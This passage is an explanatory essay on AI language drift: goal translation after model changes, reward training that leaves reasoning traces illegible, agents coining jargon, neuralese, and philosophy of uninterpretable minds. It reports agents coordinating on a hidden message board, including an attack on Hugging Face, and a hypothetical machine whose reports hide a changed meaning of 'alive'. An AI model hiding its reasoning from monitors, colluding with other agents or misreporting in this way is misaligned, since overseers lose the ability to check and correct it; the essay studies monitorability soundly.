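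In a simpler case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at either end. Then it discovers that there are five places. De Blanc looks for a translation between the old and new models that lets each predict the other. If the agent translates its place in the new corridor into the old model, takes a step there and translates back, it should arrive roughly where the same step would take it in the new model. The two models' predictions of what it will see should also match.

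A computer search for the best translation matched the two ends of the new five-place corridor with the two ends of the old four-place one. It matched the new second place with the old second and the new fourth with the old third, and divided the new middle place about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its full value, as most people would expect.

The translation is less obvious for an agent that wanted to stand in the third of the four places, which was both third from the left and second from the right. In the longer corridor, the third place from the left is the middle one and the second from the right is the fourth, and the old goal doesn't determine which one matters. De Blanc's translation gives the fourth place a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, so the agent would walk to the fourth. An agent that counted from the left would stop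 in the middle. Two exact copies with the same goal could therefore learn the same fact and end up wanting different things, even without a copying error. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals doesn't rule this out, because each copy could claim to have protected its own.

De Blanc rejects defining the agent's goal by what it perceives, even though its senses can stay the same while its theories change. He argues that the makers care about the world, and an agent that only wanted a certain thermometer reading could get it by holding the thermometer over a candle.

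People often cope with such changes easily. Someone who learns that heat is the motion of molecules still wants a warm bedroom, because the everyday concept remains useful alongside the scientific one. Language models learn both kinds of concept from human writing, so they may often cope too. The danger is greater when the new model of the world separates things that had always coincided, as "third from the left" and "second from the right" had in the short corridor.

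Suppose a machine's goal is to keep everyone in a town alive. Its first model of the world contains people, each with one body and one life. A later model contains mental processes that can be paused, copied and run elsewhere. The machine copies a sleeping baker into a computer and then destroys his body. If "alive" meant that his mental processes continued, he is still alive, but if it meant that his body did, the machine has killed him. Its makers never had to choose between these meanings because, in their experience, neither the body nor the mental processes had ever continued without the other.

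## How machines move away from human language

After copying the sleeping baker, the machine could go on reporting that everyone in town was alive, and nobody who read its reports would notice that the meaning of "alive" had changed. Machines can also change their words while keeping the same concepts and aims, as the night nurses did. Both are examples of language drift, in which a machine's usage moves away from ordinary human usage in form or in meaning.

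Language models start out using language as people do, but whether they keep doing so depends largely on what later training rewards and whom they talk to.

### One good code among millions

The philosopher David Lewis used a signalling game to explain how signs can acquire meanings by convention. A sender sees which of several situations has arisen and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and must choose the right response to the situation. Suppose the situations are a fire, a flood and a burglary, and the signals are red, blue and yellow flags. Red could mean fire, but it would work just as well if it meant flood, as long as both players understood it that way.

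A code works perfectly if every situation has its own signal. With *n* situations and *n* signals, there are *n* choices for the first situation, *n* − 1 for the second and so on, which makes *n*! codes. Three situations allow six codes, and ten allow 3,628,800. All of them work equally well, so the one a group uses depends on the group's history. Once everyone uses a code, anyone who changes it alone will be misunderstood, but a sender and receiver who change it together will still understand each other.

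Two groups that settle on their codes separately will probably not understand each other. If there are ten signals and every code is equally likely, the groups will agree on one signal on average, so an outsider who relies on the wrong code does no better than guessing.

Codes are no longer equally good if signals take effort to send or read. Suppose four situations make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of cases. A code that gives each situation a signal of two binary digits uses two digits per message, while one that gives them signals of one, two, three and three digits, respectively, uses only 1.75 on average. But the best code then depends on who is using it, because a long message may tire one reader and not another.

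A group can settle on a code without a leader. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reviews twenty years of research on the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs, propose names and learn from the result. Competing names can eventually give way to one that everyone uses. In a 2015 experiment, people earned a reward when they and a partner gave the same name to a face. One name took over when the groups mixed freely, but local names could survive when the network restricted who met whom. City St George's, University of London, reported in 2025 that groups of language models reached a consensus on linguistic norms much as human communities do. Machines that talk mostly to each other could therefore keep conventions of their own.

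### The negotiation bots of 2017

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook described programs they had trained to negotiate over a set of items, work that became the paper *Deal or No Deal?*. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports that the researchers let two of the programs adjust to each other, rewarding them for good deals but not for grammatical English. The programs' messages turned into repetitive strings that scored well but looked like nonsense. The researchers didn't want this, so they changed the training to keep the output humanlike.

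The press made it sound much more dramatic. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) at least mentioned that the researchers had needed to adjust their model. Other outlets reported that Facebook had rushed to shut down an AI because it was afraid of what the AI might do next. Dhruv Batra, then a visiting researcher at the laboratory, worked hard to explain that nobody had panicked and that the missing reward for English was an oversight. Because the two programs changed their language together, neither lost anything by leaving English. A program would have done worse by leaving English if its partner had been a human who kept to it.

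Other researchers get agents to invent languages on purpose. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) surveys experiments with agents that start with no language and need one to communicate, so they have no human usage to drift away from. In 2020, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues studied agents that started with human language. They trained small language models to play games in which one player describes an object and the other has to pick it out. The models' language drifted from human usage, and some words changed meaning.

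This could happen if, for example, the players only ever had to choose between a cat on a sofa and a dog on a lawn. They could call the cat "sofa" and never make a mistake. Anyone listening in would recognise the word but misunderstand it, and would be less likely to notice the problem than if the players were speaking gibberish.

### Why rewarding answers leaves the reasoning free

A modern language model can drift without a partner, because it writes long reasoning traces mainly for its own use. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse how this depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates sample answers complete with their reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks only the final answer. If *y* is the right answer to question *x*, the model's expected reward is the probability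 that it gives *y*, added up over every trace *z* that it might write first:

π(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z π(*z* | *x*) π(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The first factor in the sum is the probability that the model writes trace *z*, and the second is the probability that it then answers correctly. Neither depends on whether *z* is in English, so garbled traces can receive as much reward as clear ones.

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as

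LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*) ) ]

where P gives the probability that people would write each possible trace and answer. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of P/π over what people would write, and E_x averages the result over questions. The total is zero if the model writes exactly as people do. If people give a certain reply half the time and the model gives it a chance of one in a million, that reply alone adds 0.5 × ln(500,000), or about 6.6.

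A model's drift from human language provably has an upper limit when the model is trained by imitation, but not when it is trained by reward for correct answers. The limit exists because imitation training penalizes the model by −log *p* for text in its training samples, where *p* is the probability the model gives that text. If the model had almost stopped writing ordinary sentences, every ordinary sentence in the samples would add an enormous penalty, which training would reduce. But the limit can still allow a lot of drift, and imitation keeps a model close to its samples, which may come from an older model with odd habits.

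A third theorem shows that however much drift developers allow, allowing more would make a higher expected reward possible. This doesn't establish Sullivan and Koller's conclusion that developers can't keep traces readable without holding back performance, because their measure of drift also counts changes that have nothing to do with readability. Suppose people get a question right half the time and explain themselves clearly whether they are right or wrong. A model that writes equally clear explanations but is right 99% of the time has a drift of 1.6. At 99.99% the drift is 3.9, and it rises without limit as the model approaches 100% accuracy, although anyone could still read every trace.

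Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce the drift in their theorem. They argue that this still counts as drift, because typical human reasoning is wrong on problems that people find hard, so a model that kept that reasoning but gave right answers would have to mean something different by it. But the model could instead learn to write the clear, correct reasoning that people produce only occasionally.

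Their experiments are more informative about actual training, though on a small scale. They taught school arithmetic to small versions of three open model families, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, using both methods, with five runs of each. To test whether a trace was readable, they showed other models the start of it, without the question, and had them guess the answer it was leading to.

Llama's and Gemma's traces were harder to follow after training on rewards than after imitation, even between versions with similar scores. Qwen's traces were about equally easy to follow after either kind of training. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly needed to learn to stop once it had answered, whereas Llama and Gemma had more to learn. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift is a side effect of learning to do something new. This is plausible but not settled, because the evidence comes from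 three small models and one set of problems. One of Llama's traces mixes up the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which might be a change of meaning or just a small model's confusion.

The researchers also had models read traces from other runs of the same model. Llama and Gemma runs trained on rewards were worse at following each other's traces than runs trained by imitation. A possible explanation, suggested by the signalling game, is that separate runs can settle on different codes when many work equally well. Even a closely related model may therefore be unable to interpret a model's reasoning.

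### Traces that people cannot read

Larger models can write much stranger traces. Sullivan and Koller reproduce part of a trace by OpenAI's GPT-5 that contains the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" shortly before it turns to the final code. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, measured the legibility of traces from 14 models. Three, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed in nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then finished with a coherent reply. Larger models tended to write less legible traces than smaller ones trained in the same way, and legibility fell as the questions became harder.

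Jose also cut traces off once their legibility fell below a threshold and made the models answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts were useful. But the cut also removed any readable steps that came after it, and it reduced the computation available to the model, since every extra token adds some, whatever the token is. Replacing only the odd words with other odd words would better test whether those particular words matter.

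Some of the odd text may have no function. Reinforcement learning also strengthens tokens that contributed nothing to a successful attempt, so a word that turns up in a few good solutions by chance can become a habit. Jose lists such leftovers among the possible explanations. They would be hard to read because they have no meaning, and it would be a mistake to interpret them as an efficient private language. A model that repeats an irrelevant word several times in a row is using more tokens than it needs.

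Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible in Jose's study, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to end in gibberish. But Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic's review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of newer Claude models. The review's most notable finding was illegible reasoning during long attempts in a few reinforcement-learning environments.

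It is also hard to tell whether a readable model would have stayed readable without training that encouraged it. DeepSeek's researchers found that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. When they discouraged the mixing, the traces became easier to read but the model performed worse. If other developers train their models on readable examples before or after reinforcement learning, a clear trace may reflect that training more than any tendency to keep to English.

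### When reasoning drifts into English

A model can also drift from one human language to another. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes models that started reasoning in English although they received their problems in other languages, a change it calls cross-lingual collapse. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model on arithmetic problems in Ukrainian. The share of test problems it solved rose from 54% to 71%, but Ukrainian words fell from about 83% of its reasoning to 0.3%, and English rose to 97%.

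During training, the model occasionally tried a solution in English. Those attempts succeeded more often, so training made the model use English more. Harder problems strengthened the effect. A Qwen model trained on easy Korean problems still did 94% of its reasoning in Korean, but when the researchers added harder problems, the share fell to 14.5%. On a more difficult test, its accuracy rose from 27% to 47% while its use of Korean fell from 86.5% to 2%.

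However, Llama kept reasoning mostly in Chinese or Japanese when it trained on problems in those languages. An extra reward for consistency also kept the Ukrainian model reasoning almost entirely in Ukrainian, but slightly lowered its accuracy.

These models seem to have moved towards the language they reasoned best in, which was English because of the text they learned from. English happens to be widely read. A later machine that learned mostly from other machines' writing might reason best in something else, and the same process would then move it away from language that people can read.

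### Jargon in simulated towns

A model's use of language can change even after training. The New York company Emergence runs simulated towns where AI agents live together for days or weeks. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World*, their paper on the platform, that most tests of agents resemble exams and miss behaviour that takes longer to develop.

*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes the company's second experiment, which ran eight towns of ten agents each for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single model, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools, real news and the current weather in New York. The town that ran on Grok collapsed on the fourth day.

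Within days, nearly 55% of the messages in the Gemini town were unintelligible to the researchers, as were 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town. The share reached 20% for DeepSeek but stayed below 5% for Qwen and Mistral almost throughout. Some of the new expressions had definite meanings. GPT agents used "clean null" 863 times to mean that a signal had been verified as absent and that its absence was itself evidence. Claude agents used "name-first" 1,065 times to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it. In the mixed town, "cold read" meant an independent check that settled a dispute.

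A Claude agent also described "a paper that ate three cold hands", where "cold hands" meant independent reviewers. SmarterArticles calls this compression, because a reader who knows the parts can work out the whole. A glossary would explain much of it, as with the nurses' notes, but couldn't explain terms that refer to nothing. Baronchelli agrees that nobody has shown the agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding their conversations, but notes that some of their technical jargon had no clear referent.

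An agent running on Mistral coined the most repeated new phrase, a warning that "the ledger remembers", which agents used about 5,000 times, according to SmarterArticles. The Mistral town was still one of the easiest to follow, so a group can coin and spread expressions without becoming unintelligible.

Emergence ran each town only once, so nobody knows how much the percentages would vary between runs. They also depend on who is reading. An outsider who opened the messages of ten human colleagues after two weeks on a project might also be lost, and the published figures don't include a comparison with human teams. The agents ran on models that had finished training, so their new usage presumably lasted only in their memories and messages. A later model could pick it up if a developer trained it on those conversations.

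Controlled experiments may help explain when agents move away from human language. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) presents GlossoGen, a platform for running them. In one scenario, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill. One agent is with the patient and can describe its symptoms to the other, a doctor who can give instructions from a distance. The patient deteriorates as they talk, which gives them a reason to shorten the expressions they use most. In another scenario, a spot-the-difference game, agents under pressure did develop their own language.

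A more serious case arose in 2026, when agents in OpenAI's tests discovered a shared message board and used it to coordinate several projects, including an attack on the company Hugging Face. Baronchelli reports that terms such as "hold", "veto" and "owner" acquired practical force there. A dictionary would give the usual meanings of these ordinary English words, but not what the other agents were now expected to do when they saw one.

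### English that is harder to read

Most people encounter a milder form of drift in what machines write to them. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Claude, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) investigated whether such writing is common. They collected 120 chat conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier.

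The researchers counted features that earlier studies had linked to reading difficulty. These included three or more nouns in a row, long gaps between related words, pairs of words that never occur together in a reference collection, nouns used as verbs (as in "calendar it"), and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject. They compared the models' writing with human writing, and with paraphrases they made by translating each of the models' sentences into Japanese and back. If a feature was rarer in the paraphrases, the models had probably used it in place of a more ordinary wording with the same meaning.

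All nine stronger models used inanimate subjects with such verbs, and unusual word sequences, more often than people did. Both features became rarer in the paraphrases. The models tended to leave out optional words, using phrases like "the house the contractors built" rather than "the house that the contractors built". Among three versions of Olmo, the difference from people in unusual word sequences was smallest for the version trained mainly to predict text, larger for the one trained to follow instructions, and largest for the one trained to reason.

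Translation software tends to smooth out anyone's style, so part of the change would probably occur with human writing too. The software can't explain the whole change, because the sentences of Llama and the basic Olmo model changed little. The human chat in the comparison came from film subtitles, which aren't typical conversation. The main results are also based on counts of features that usually make text hard to read, not on reading times or comprehension tests.

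Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code rewards dense writing. People forget the start of a long sentence, and small redundant words help them keep track. A language model can look back at everything in its context, so it gains less from these words. To test the idea, the researchers trained a model with a penalty for length. It learned to save tokens by using the shorter of two equivalent constructions, even when this made its writing less humanlike. The preference spread to constructions that had not appeared in that training.

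The trend can reverse, however, so more capable models are not always harder to read. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and the difference was clear in eight of them.

### Reasoning without words

Even a garbled reasoning trace consists of tokens that people can see. In neuralese, the network would reason through its internal numbers, leaving no words to read. Neuralese is attractive because it can carry more information. One token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A list of 5,000 internal numbers with 16 bits each can hold 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much, although a network would be unlikely to use all of it.

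In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares an ordinary model's trace to the working people jot down for a hard math problem. If one pass through the network can perform 100 steps that each depend on the one before, a calculation with 10,000 such steps needs at least 100 passes, and the model writes a token after each. If a pass could perform all 10,000, the model could give the answer without writing anything first.

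One way to lengthen a pass is recurrent depth, in which a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) sends its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes a token. This design is also called a looped transformer. Using 12 layers four times makes a calculation 48 layers deep, but the developer stores only 12 layers' worth of adjustable numbers. That can make a model cheaper to run for a given level of performance.

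How readable a model's reasoning is depends more on how much the model can work out before it has to write something down than on whether it uses looping. Even an ordinary network with 48 separate layers performs 48 layers of calculation between tokens, which nobody can read directly. As models work out more between tokens, a smaller part of their reasoning needs to pass through human language. Nothing in the training would then favour an internal code that people could understand, though tools that translate internal activity into text might recover some of the reasoning. Roden goes further and imagines posthumans who think without symbols.

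### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

Neuralese became news on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model used recurrent depth. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source. Fortune (2026) said the method applied to part of the model's architecture. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

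Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence, and when Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to his reply. If Pachocki is right, Astra is far from full neuralese. In the example above, doubling the steps in a pass from 100 to 200 would cut the minimum number of tokens from 100 to 50, so the model would still have to write down much of a long calculation. His figure doesn't show how clearly Astra writes.

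Whether looping has made Astra's reasoning harder to follow is a separate question. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, quotes Pachocki as admitting that reading models' reasoning to monitor them is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Pachocki attributed the trend to causes other than changes in architecture. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, blamed the models' growing intelligence. Greater intelligence could make monitoring harder even when a model writes clear English, because a stronger model may make fewer mistakes and need fewer notes. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra lists preserving the ability to monitor reasoning as a core research goal.

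OpenAI stands to benefit from this explanation, but Sebastian Raschka, an independent writer on machine learning, is also sceptical of the reports. According to Sify, he considers the link between looping and hidden reasoning much weaker than some headlines suggested, and there is no public confirmation that the architecture is responsible. Training the same model with and without looping, then comparing the traces at equal ability, would be a much better test than comparing Astra with its predecessors.

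## Whether a mind could be beyond human interpretation

Someone who can't follow a machine's reasoning may only need more time or better tools. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) gave a reason to think this is true of anything that speaks. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, he argued that people could never have evidence of a language wholly untranslatable into their own. If he is right, the makers of a mind child that talks could understand at least some of what it says, and they would have no reason to think it was talking if they could understand none of it.

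Davidson attacks the idea that creatures may sort the world by conceptual schemes so different that one cannot state what another believes. He ties schemes to languages. Speakers who can translate each other share a scheme, so only a failure to translate some or all sentences could reveal a different one.

### Interpreting a complete stranger

Radical interpretation means working out what a speaker means and believes from behaviour and circumstances alone. Meaning and belief are hard to separate at the start. Suppose a stranger says "gavo" whenever it starts to rain. The word may mean that it is raining, if she believes it is. But if she is convinced each time that the sky is clear, it may mean that the sky is clear. An interpreter who knew either the word's meaning or her beliefs could work out the other, but a newcomer knows neither.

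In Davidson's account, the newcomer first finds out when the stranger holds a sentence true. The newcomer then assumes that the stranger is right about most things, and translates her sentences so that, in the newcomer's own view, they are true when she accepts them. Interpretation requires this assumption, which Davidson calls the principle of charity. Without it, any sentence could have any meaning, given strange enough beliefs, and no evidence would favour one translation over another. Once a translation is working, the newcomer can start to find the stranger's mistakes, for example when she calls out "gavo" because someone upstairs has emptied a bucket.

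People also reinterpret each other's words within a single language. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the rear one stands. If the friend has good eyes and a clear view, he probably sees where the mast is and uses the word "yawl" differently. Similarly, if the machine that copied the baker and destroyed his body plainly knows what happened to the body and still reports that he is alive, its makers should suspect that it now uses "alive" differently.

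### Whether anyone could have evidence of an untranslatable language

If the newcomer works for years and cannot match a single sentence with anything, she has no grounds for attributing any particular belief to the stranger, and so none for treating the sounds as assertions. They might be speech or just a noise like a refrigerator's hum. Davidson believes that whatever we cannot interpret as language is not language, but he thinks it would be unsatisfactory to make this true by definition. He therefore considers whether anything besides interpretability could identify a language and its conceptual scheme.

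One proposal is that a language organises the world, or experience. Davidson compares this to organising a closet, which means arranging the shoes and shirts in it. An instruction to arrange the closet itself, and not the things inside, would be bewildering. An alien language could likewise organise the world only by dealing with separate things in it, and if we can pick out the same things, we can translate much of what the aliens say about them.

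The other proposal is that a scheme fits the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory which fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is true. An alien scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable", and he doubts that we understand what that means. He relies on a test devised by the logician Alfred Tarski. A satisfactory theory of truth for any language must yield statements like this one for German: "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of each statement translates the sentence quoted in the first half. Davidson concludes that we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translation into one we know.

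Aune (1987), in *Conceptual Relativism*, disputes both parts of this. A scheme need not be largely true, since it might misrepresent the world and deserve rejection for that reason. Truth also seems to have little to do with translation. An assertion is true if the things it is about are as the speaker says they are, and that relation doesn't depend on dictionaries. Aune's position is the stronger one. We can use Tarski's test to state in English what would make a foreign sentence true, but the test gives no reason to think that nothing makes the sentence true when we can't do so.

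Davidson's point about evidence survives this criticism, but it limits only what people could recognise. A language might exist that no human could ever identify as one. The point also needs qualifying, because people can have good reason to think something is a language before they can read it. Archaeologists are confident that Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete, records a language, because they know that people wrote it and what people use writing for. Makers would have similar grounds for thinking that a mind child descended from language users was still talking, even if nobody had yet translated what it said. Evidence that nobody could ever translate its language would be much harder to get.

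Davidson also considers a chain of languages in which English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. A line of mind children could produce such a chain if each generation could talk to the next while the differences added up. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian told us so, we might wonder whether we had understood the statement correctly.

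But people could test the go-between. They could show an object to the Plutonian alone, let the two confer, and then ask the Saturnian what it was. A thousand correct answers would be excellent evidence that the Plutonian had said something. They would also show that English can express some of what Plutonians say, so the failure of translation would no longer be total. People would have to take the Saturnian's word for the rest, as most of us take a mathematician's word that a paper we can't read contains a proof. That is weaker evidence than a translation, but Davidson is too quick to treat it as no evidence at all.

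### Languages that people can learn but not translate

Davidson accepts that translation can fail in places, but he thinks we can make sense of the failures because so much else succeeds. He sees no clear line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs. If aliens reject a sentence that we would translate as something obvious, we can say that they disagree with us or that we have mistranslated them, and there is no general principle for choosing between the two. He concludes that we could never have good grounds for thinking that someone else's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike ours. He adds that it would be equally wrong to announce that all speakers share one scheme, because if we can't make sense of there being several schemes, we can't make sense of there being just one.

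The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", but Davidson points out that Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences say. Aune defends Whorf with an example from Nootka, a language of Canada's Pacific coast. Whorf translated one sentence as "he invites people to a feast" but complained that this imposed a subject and predicate that the original lacks. The original combines elements meaning boiling or cooking, its result, eating, those who eat, and going for them. Whorf could offer only what he called a crude paraphrase.

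Aune observes that this doesn't suggest Whorf misunderstood Nootka. If he could talk successfully with its speakers, he understood it, even if its parts matched those of English poorly. Howard Sankey makes the related point that someone could use a third language to argue that two others can't be translated into each other. That person wouldn't have to express the untranslatable parts in either of the two.

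People might therefore be able to learn a mind child's language even if they couldn't translate it, as children learn a first language without having another to translate it into. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves learned something that the researchers could describe only roughly in words. But the grandmasters were among the world's best players, and Whorf was learning a language that other people already spoke.

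### Nagel's reply

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues against the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of, if not now then after learning more. He thinks this view makes reality depend on the reach of human minds, calls it a form of idealism, and names Davidson as someone who holds it. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) examines his argument.

Nagel argues against it by considering people with the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old, who will never understand some truths that other people understand easily. Beings might exist whose minds exceed ours by as much as ours exceed these people's, and there may be truths that only those beings could grasp. A nine-year-old shares many concepts with a physicist, so the argument doesn't require the beings to have no concepts in common with us, a possibility that McGinn describes in *On the Concept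 of a Conceptual Scheme*.

Edward thinks Nagel explains why his own view is natural but doesn't refute Davidson, because he never discusses Davidson's appeal to Tarski. Edward also argues that Davidson could accept Nagel's conclusion. Edward imagines a child who knows how to play chess and watches a player resign. Other spectators explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they show the moves on the board. The child can't follow, and tests suggest that the child never will except in simple positions. Yet the explanation involves only kings, moves and other things the child knows about.

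Something can therefore be expressible in a person's language and still be beyond that person's understanding. A machine might translate everything it knows into English, as Davidson would expect, without its makers understanding the result. A proof of ten million short lines might use only familiar words, but at one line a second it would take 116 days to read without sleep, and no reader would remember the beginning. Even if Davidson's argument shows that people could translate a mind child's sentences, it doesn't show that they would understand the translation.

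### Descendants outside the human system

Davidson and Nagel discuss strangers in general. The philosopher David Roden is concerned with strangers who would descend from us. Roden doesn't define humanity by a list of essential properties. He describes a planet-wide network, which he calls the Wide Human, made up of biological humans together with the languages, institutions, tools and domestic animals that depend on them and that they depend on in turn. A toothbrush belongs to it. His definition of descent is recursive, which means that it applies to its own results. An entity is a wide human descendant if it comes from a technically mediated process caused by either

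- (A) a part of the Wide Human, or
- (B) a wide human descendant.

If engineers build a machine that designs a second machine, which designs a third, the first qualifies under (A) and the other two under (B). The rule covers any number of generations, and a descendant can be an edited human, an uploaded mind or a program.

A descendant becomes posthuman through what Roden calls disconnection, when technical alteration lets it leave the Wide Human and function and reproduce without it. The wide descendants of a posthuman are also posthuman. Moravec's "wild" machines would qualify, but Roden noted that artificial intelligence in 2013 did not, because people had to build, maintain and power it. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) adds that only agents can disconnect, so a discarded phone does not become posthuman when it stops being useful.

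Roden's definition doesn't specify what posthumans are like. If a disconnected machine on a distant planet grew a human baby from stored cells, the baby would be posthuman, even though any parent could interpret its crying. But a network that nobody could interpret would still be part of the Wide Human if it ran on the local electricity supply. Whether humans could understand a disconnected mind depends on the kind of mind, and Roden describes two kinds that they might be unable to understand.

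### Thinking without sentences

In the first case, posthumans share what Roden calls a non-symbolic workspace, a medium for rich thought without language. He gives few details, but suppose a team of posthumans is building a bridge and one of them notices a slack cable. Instead of telling the others, that builder might adjust a model of the bridge that they all have in mind, and the others would at once find themselves thinking about a bridge with a slack cable. If the workspace did everything that language does for them, they might stop using language and eventually lose it.

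Roden suggests that they might also lose propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content a sentence can express, such as the belief that Lima is in Peru. He takes the link between language and belief partly from Davidson, who held that a believer has to understand what it is to be mistaken, and that this requires comparing one's beliefs with other people's in a common language.

In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies distinguishes several senses of having a concept of belief, including having the full concept that psychologists study in children, being able to attribute mental states to others, and merely grasping that there is an objective world. The bridge builders could grasp that there is an objective world without any sentences. If their model shows a taut cable and the real one is slack, they can notice the mismatch and correct the model. To do so, they must treat the model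 as something that can be wrong, and it seems natural to say that they had believed the cable was taut.

Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages doesn't rule these creatures out, because they have no language to translate. He would have objected to them anyway, since he held that nobody could lose language altogether and still think. But if they kept building safe bridges after their last conversation, it would be hard to argue that they had stopped thinking.

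Minds that don't accept sentences would be difficult to interpret, because radical interpretation begins with sentences that someone accepts. Human observers would have to work from behaviour alone. If such minds built a bridge and always replaced its frayed cables, observers could reasonably infer that they wanted it to stay up, but might never learn why they preferred one design to another. Roden thinks that such a disconnection could happen gradually, and that some posthumans might keep a vestigial ability to converse. Others might think both in sentences and in the new format, and serve as interpreters.

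### The agent that can rewrite itself

Roden's second case is the hyperplastic agent, which can make changes as fine as it likes to any part of its structure without losing its agency or its ability to make more changes. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden imagines such an agent disliking some memories that the taste of milk brings back. A human might need hours of therapy, but the hyperplastic agent can find the connections responsible and cut them.

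The argument starts from anomalous monism, Davidson's account of mind and body. Suppose Helen sees blood in the kitchen and so comes to believe that Justin was murdered. Davidson holds that her belief is a physical event and that a strict law covers what happened, but only when we describe it in physical terms. No strict law connects blood in kitchens with beliefs about murder. Facts about Helen's neurons don't depend on what makes sense of her, but we decide what she believes by considering what would make the best sense of everything she says and does, and we may revise our view when we learn more about her.

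From this starting point, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Every mental state of the agent is also a physical state, but no law says which kinds of physical state go with which kinds of mental state.
2. The agent therefore cannot reliably infer from a planned physical change what it will believe or want afterwards.
3. Rough rules based on earlier changes won't help, because the agent may have altered the structure that made them work.
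4. The agent therefore cannot use the ideas of belief and desire to plan its changes or predict its own behaviour.
5. Nobody else can use those ideas to predict it either, since it might change itself at any moment.
6. Radical interpretation depends on those ideas, so humans could not interpret the agent.

Roden acknowledges that some philosophers would reject the first step. They may think that psychology can reduce to physics without laws linking the two, or that no science has exceptionless laws, so psychology is not unusual in lacking them. He sets these objections aside and asks what follows if Davidson was right.

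Even if Davidson was right, the second step doesn't follow. He denied that *strict* laws connect the mental with the physical, but people often make reliable predictions without strict laws. Anyone who has drunk four glasses of wine before can roughly predict how another four would affect their judgement. Researchers who strengthen the pattern associated with refusal in a language model can expect it to refuse more requests, although no law of nature guarantees that it will.

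Roden would answer with the third step, that such rules fail for an agent with no stable structure. But an agent with this much control over its structure could presumably copy itself, change the copy and then talk to it. If the copy still spoke and acted as though it cared about the same things, the original would have learned the change's psychological effect by ordinary interpretation, without any laws. This method would be fallible, because the agent could easily fail to ask about an unexpected change, such as the liking for owls that student models picked up from lists of numbers in the subliminal learning experiments. Still, the agent would have some idea of what the change would do, like someone choosing a medicine with uncertain side effects.

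The fifth step infers what the agent is likely to do from what it could do. If everyone carried a pill that erased the memory of their home address, people would still expect their neighbours to come home in the evening, because hardly anyone would want to take it. A hyperplastic agent may likewise have good reason to leave most of itself alone. Roden accepts that it would have an agenda and would not tinker with itself arbitrarily, but he argues that the agenda would have to be in physical terms. Even so, if an agent keeps steering itself towards a certain physical structure, avoids whatever would prevent this and chooses effective means, an observer could sensibly say that it wants that structure.

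### From useless concepts to absent beliefs

Even if hyperplastic agents had no use for the ideas of belief and desire, they could still have beliefs and desires. Bees have no use for the idea of a hexagon, but the cells of a honeycomb are still roughly hexagonal. Roden concludes that the vocabulary of belief would be useless to hyperplastic agents, which he calls its instrumental elimination. He distinguishes this from showing that the vocabulary describes nothing, and his first premise assumes that some of the agents' states have true psychological descriptions.

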